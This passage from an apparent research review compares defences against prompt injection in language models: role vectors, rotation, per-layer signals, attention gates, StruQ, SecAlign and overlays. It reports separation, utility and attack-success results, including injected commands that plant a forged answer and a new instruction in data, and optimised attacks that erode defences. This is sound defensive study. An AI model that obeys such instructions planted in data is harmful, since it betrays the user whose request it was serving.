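Rotation improved separation in all six models, by 12 to 44 points. Mistral 7B gained the most, but its utility fell from 45% to 25%, so its separation score covers only a quarter of the tasks. Utility in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 70% to 63%. A 90-degree rotation gave the best separation of the eight angles tested in Qwen3 8B.

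Zverev and colleagues found that role vectors did no better than markers, with an average resistance of 56% against 55%. This conflicts with Wu and colleagues' result, although both teams tested Llama 2 13B on the same four kinds of attack. Almost all of the disagreement about role vectors comes from one attack, which puts a forged answer and then a new instruction into the data. Models with role vectors resisted it 40% of the time in Wu and colleagues' test and 1% of the time in Zverev and colleagues' test.

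I suspect that this training doesn't reliably teach the model to use the role vector. Without attacks in the data, markers and wording already indicate which text is the instruction, so the model can learn the right replies without the vector. A rotation is harder to ignore, because the model has to learn to read the rotated words.

### Signals inside the network

Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected that a signal added only at the input weakens on its way through the layers. They therefore add a role vector at every layer:

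$$h'_{i,\ell} = h_{i,\ell} + S_\ell[k_i]$$

Here $h_{i,\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ entering layer $\ell$, $k_i$ is the token's privilege level, and each layer has its own table $S_\ell$ of learned vectors. With three levels, the tables add about 400,000 parameters to Llama 3.1 8B.

They compared this design with delimiters and with input-only role vectors in three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, giving all versions the same training, including attacks. No handwritten attack succeeded more than 1% of the time against any version, so those attacks don't show which design is most robust. On SEP, vectors at every layer gave the best separation in all three models. With preference training, this design also had the highest utility, but with ordinary fine-tuning, its utility sometimes fell below that of a model without role signals.

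Qwen2.5 7B's hidden states are much larger than Llama's, and the role vectors worked poorly in it until Kariyappa and Suh made the vectors' starting values five times larger. The effect of an added role signal therefore depends on its size relative to the rest of the residual stream. At a token with a massive activation, normalisation would shrink the signal to almost nothing. Some markers may be attention sinks with such activations, which is a reason to put the signal on ordinary words as well.

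Shilov and colleagues leave the hidden states alone and use the role signal to change attention. Their software labels each token as trusted, untrusted or template, and each head learns a gate for each pair of labels:

$$\tilde a_{ij} = \frac{\sigma(g_{c_i c_j})\, e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} \sigma(g_{c_i c_l})\, e^{z_{il}}}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the usual attention score, $c_i$ is the label of token $i$, and $\sigma(g)$ is a gate between 0 and 1. If a trusted and an untrusted token have equal scores but gates of 1 and 0.1, the untrusted token's share of their combined attention weight falls from 50% to 9%. Other heads can keep their gates near 1, so the model can still read a web page it has to summarise.

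Template tokens, including the first-token sink, have their own label, so a head can close its gate to tool output and still put surplus attention on the sink. This fits the by-product view, in which the sink is useful to the head but does not identify the speaker.

Attacks optimised against a particular defence reduced most of these gains, though signals inside the network generally held up better than signals at the input.

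### Training on boundary markers alone

Training can also strengthen a model's response to ordinary boundary markers. In StruQ, reserved tokens separate the instruction from the data, and fine-tuning on examples with injected commands teaches the model to ignore commands in the data. SecAlign uses similar markers but trains the model on pairs of replies to prefer the one that follows the user's instruction over the one that follows the injected command.

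*Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) compared several methods trained on the same data. An overlay is a set of small networks that edit the hidden states of marked tokens at every layer except the first, while the model's weights stay frozen. A simpler control added one learned vector per layer to the same tokens. The other controls fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B with small add-on matrices. The last column shows how often attacks from TensorTrust, which were unlike the training data, took over the model.

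| Method | SEP separation | SEP utility | TensorTrust attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 24.3% | 92.5% | 35.3% |
| Fine-tuning, no marker | 97.8% | 63.8% | 11.6% |
| Fine-tuning, special tokens | 98.1% | 68.4% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning, plain-text delimiters | 97.4% | 80.3% | 12.2% |
| SecAlign's training, special tokens | 95.4% | 14.7% | 26.2% |
| One vector per layer, frozen model | 98.4% | 92.9% | 13.1% |
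| Overlay, frozen model | 98.8% | 93.1% | 6.4% |

Fine-tuning reached 98% separation without any new role signal, but the model then answered only 64% of the extra questions in the trusted instruction. It had learned to skip a type of question more than to recognise where the question came from, similar to the attack memorisation Ye and colleagues describe. A high separation score is therefore evidence of role perception only if utility also stays high.

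The two frozen versions meet that condition. Part of their advantage may come from the frozen weights, because these leave the processing of trusted text unchanged. Penman did not test fine-tuned weights together with a signal on every token. On TensorTrust, special tokens at the boundaries worked better than one vector per layer, so marking every token isn't always better.

Shilov and colleagues found further costs in gpt-oss-20b, on prompts that contained only trusted text:

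| Test | Unmodified | SecAlign | ASIDE | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, no worked examples | 83.0% | 82.8% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| MMLU, five worked examples | 82.3% | 54.4% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, no worked examples | 72.0% | 71.6% | 71.7% | 72.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, five worked examples | 68.3% | 59.4% | 52.1% | 67.2% |

ASIDE also completed only 10% of AgentDojo's tasks, because it rarely produced usable tool calls, so its good results on Zverev and colleagues' single-request tests don't extend to agents. Shilov and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning many weights on short, single-turn examples trains in behavior that fails elsewhere. Their gates have 18,432 trainable parameters, compared with 38 million for SecAlign.

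*LLMON* tests markup that can label several instructions in one prompt and name the one to carry out. After fine-tuning on 2.9 billion tokens in this format, two models with about 3 billion parameters chose the right instruction in 84% and 83% of 100 test prompts. Versions trained on the same kind of data in a chat template scored 0% and 0.4%. This comparison overstates the value of the special tokens, because only the *LLMON* versions were trained to choose among competing instructions. The *LLMON* versions' MMLU scores fell from 62% to 43% in one model and from 65% to 47% in the other, but the chat-template versions' scores fell about as much.

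A second experiment in *LLMON* used the boundaries without any training. The software blocked attention to the instructions the prompt had not selected, which raised accuracy in three instruction-tuned models from 41–43% to 69–72%. Like the attention gates, this method relies on the software to supply role information.

### Whether the internal representations became cleaner

Zverev and colleagues also examined their models' internal representations by training a linear probe at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. To make wording a less reliable cue, they replaced half of the data passages with instructions. With only boundary markers, the probe worked well only after several layers. With role vectors, its accuracy was 100% at the input but fell in later layers to about the level of the marker-only model. With rotation, its accuracy was also 100% at the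 input and remained the highest of all the versions in later layers.

Perfect accuracy at the input follows from the design, so the results from later layers are more informative. They support Kariyappa and Suh's suspicion that an input-only signal can fade with depth, at least for added vectors, but they don't show that the model uses what remains. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) illustrates the difference between a role that is readable and one the model uses, in unmodified versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. It presented the same content as an instruction or as data, either plain or in quotation marks, and found that the role was readable even apart from such surface features. Yet the role direction barely distinguished successful attacks from failed ones at layers 4 to 8. The AUROC rose to 0.82 at layer 12 and 0.84 at layer 24.

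Zverev and colleagues also trained a classifier for each model to detect whether a hidden state represents an instruction. It flagged 39% of the tokens in questions planted in the data in the marker-only model, and 15% in the rotated model. The classifier for the rotated model may have caused part of this drop, because it learned from rotated examples of data and could have detected the rotation itself.

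Their intervention is better evidence. In 1,000 SEP tasks, they gave the planted question's tokens their unrotated vectors while leaving the words, their order and the markers unchanged. The model then answered the question almost twice as often. The role signal on those words therefore affects behaviour, and template tokens alone don't determine whether the model answers. The final decision may still happen at the template tokens after they receive the role signal, as the refusal experiments suggest.

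Shilov and colleagues came closest to testing role confusion directly. They found that role probes recognised tool output much better with the gates in place. But they used ordinary tasks for that test, and have not shown that the probes would also recognise a command inside tool output as tool text when it is written in a user's style, which is the harder case.

Penman's experiments with program code are evidence against the strongest form of the style view, that style always outweighs an explicit signal. When an overlay marked a snippet in another language as Python, JavaScript, Ruby or C, the model named the marked language every time it was asked which language the snippet was in. Asked to copy such snippets, it rewrote them in the marked language 97% of the time. The code contained plain cues to its real language, but the model had been trained to follow the overlay instead. ASIDE's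 training, which contained no attacks, had a weaker effect on planted questions. With rotation, Qwen2.5 7B still answered 36% of the planted questions that it would also answer if they were in the instruction. A signal on every token can outweigh the cues in the text, but how far it does so depends on training.
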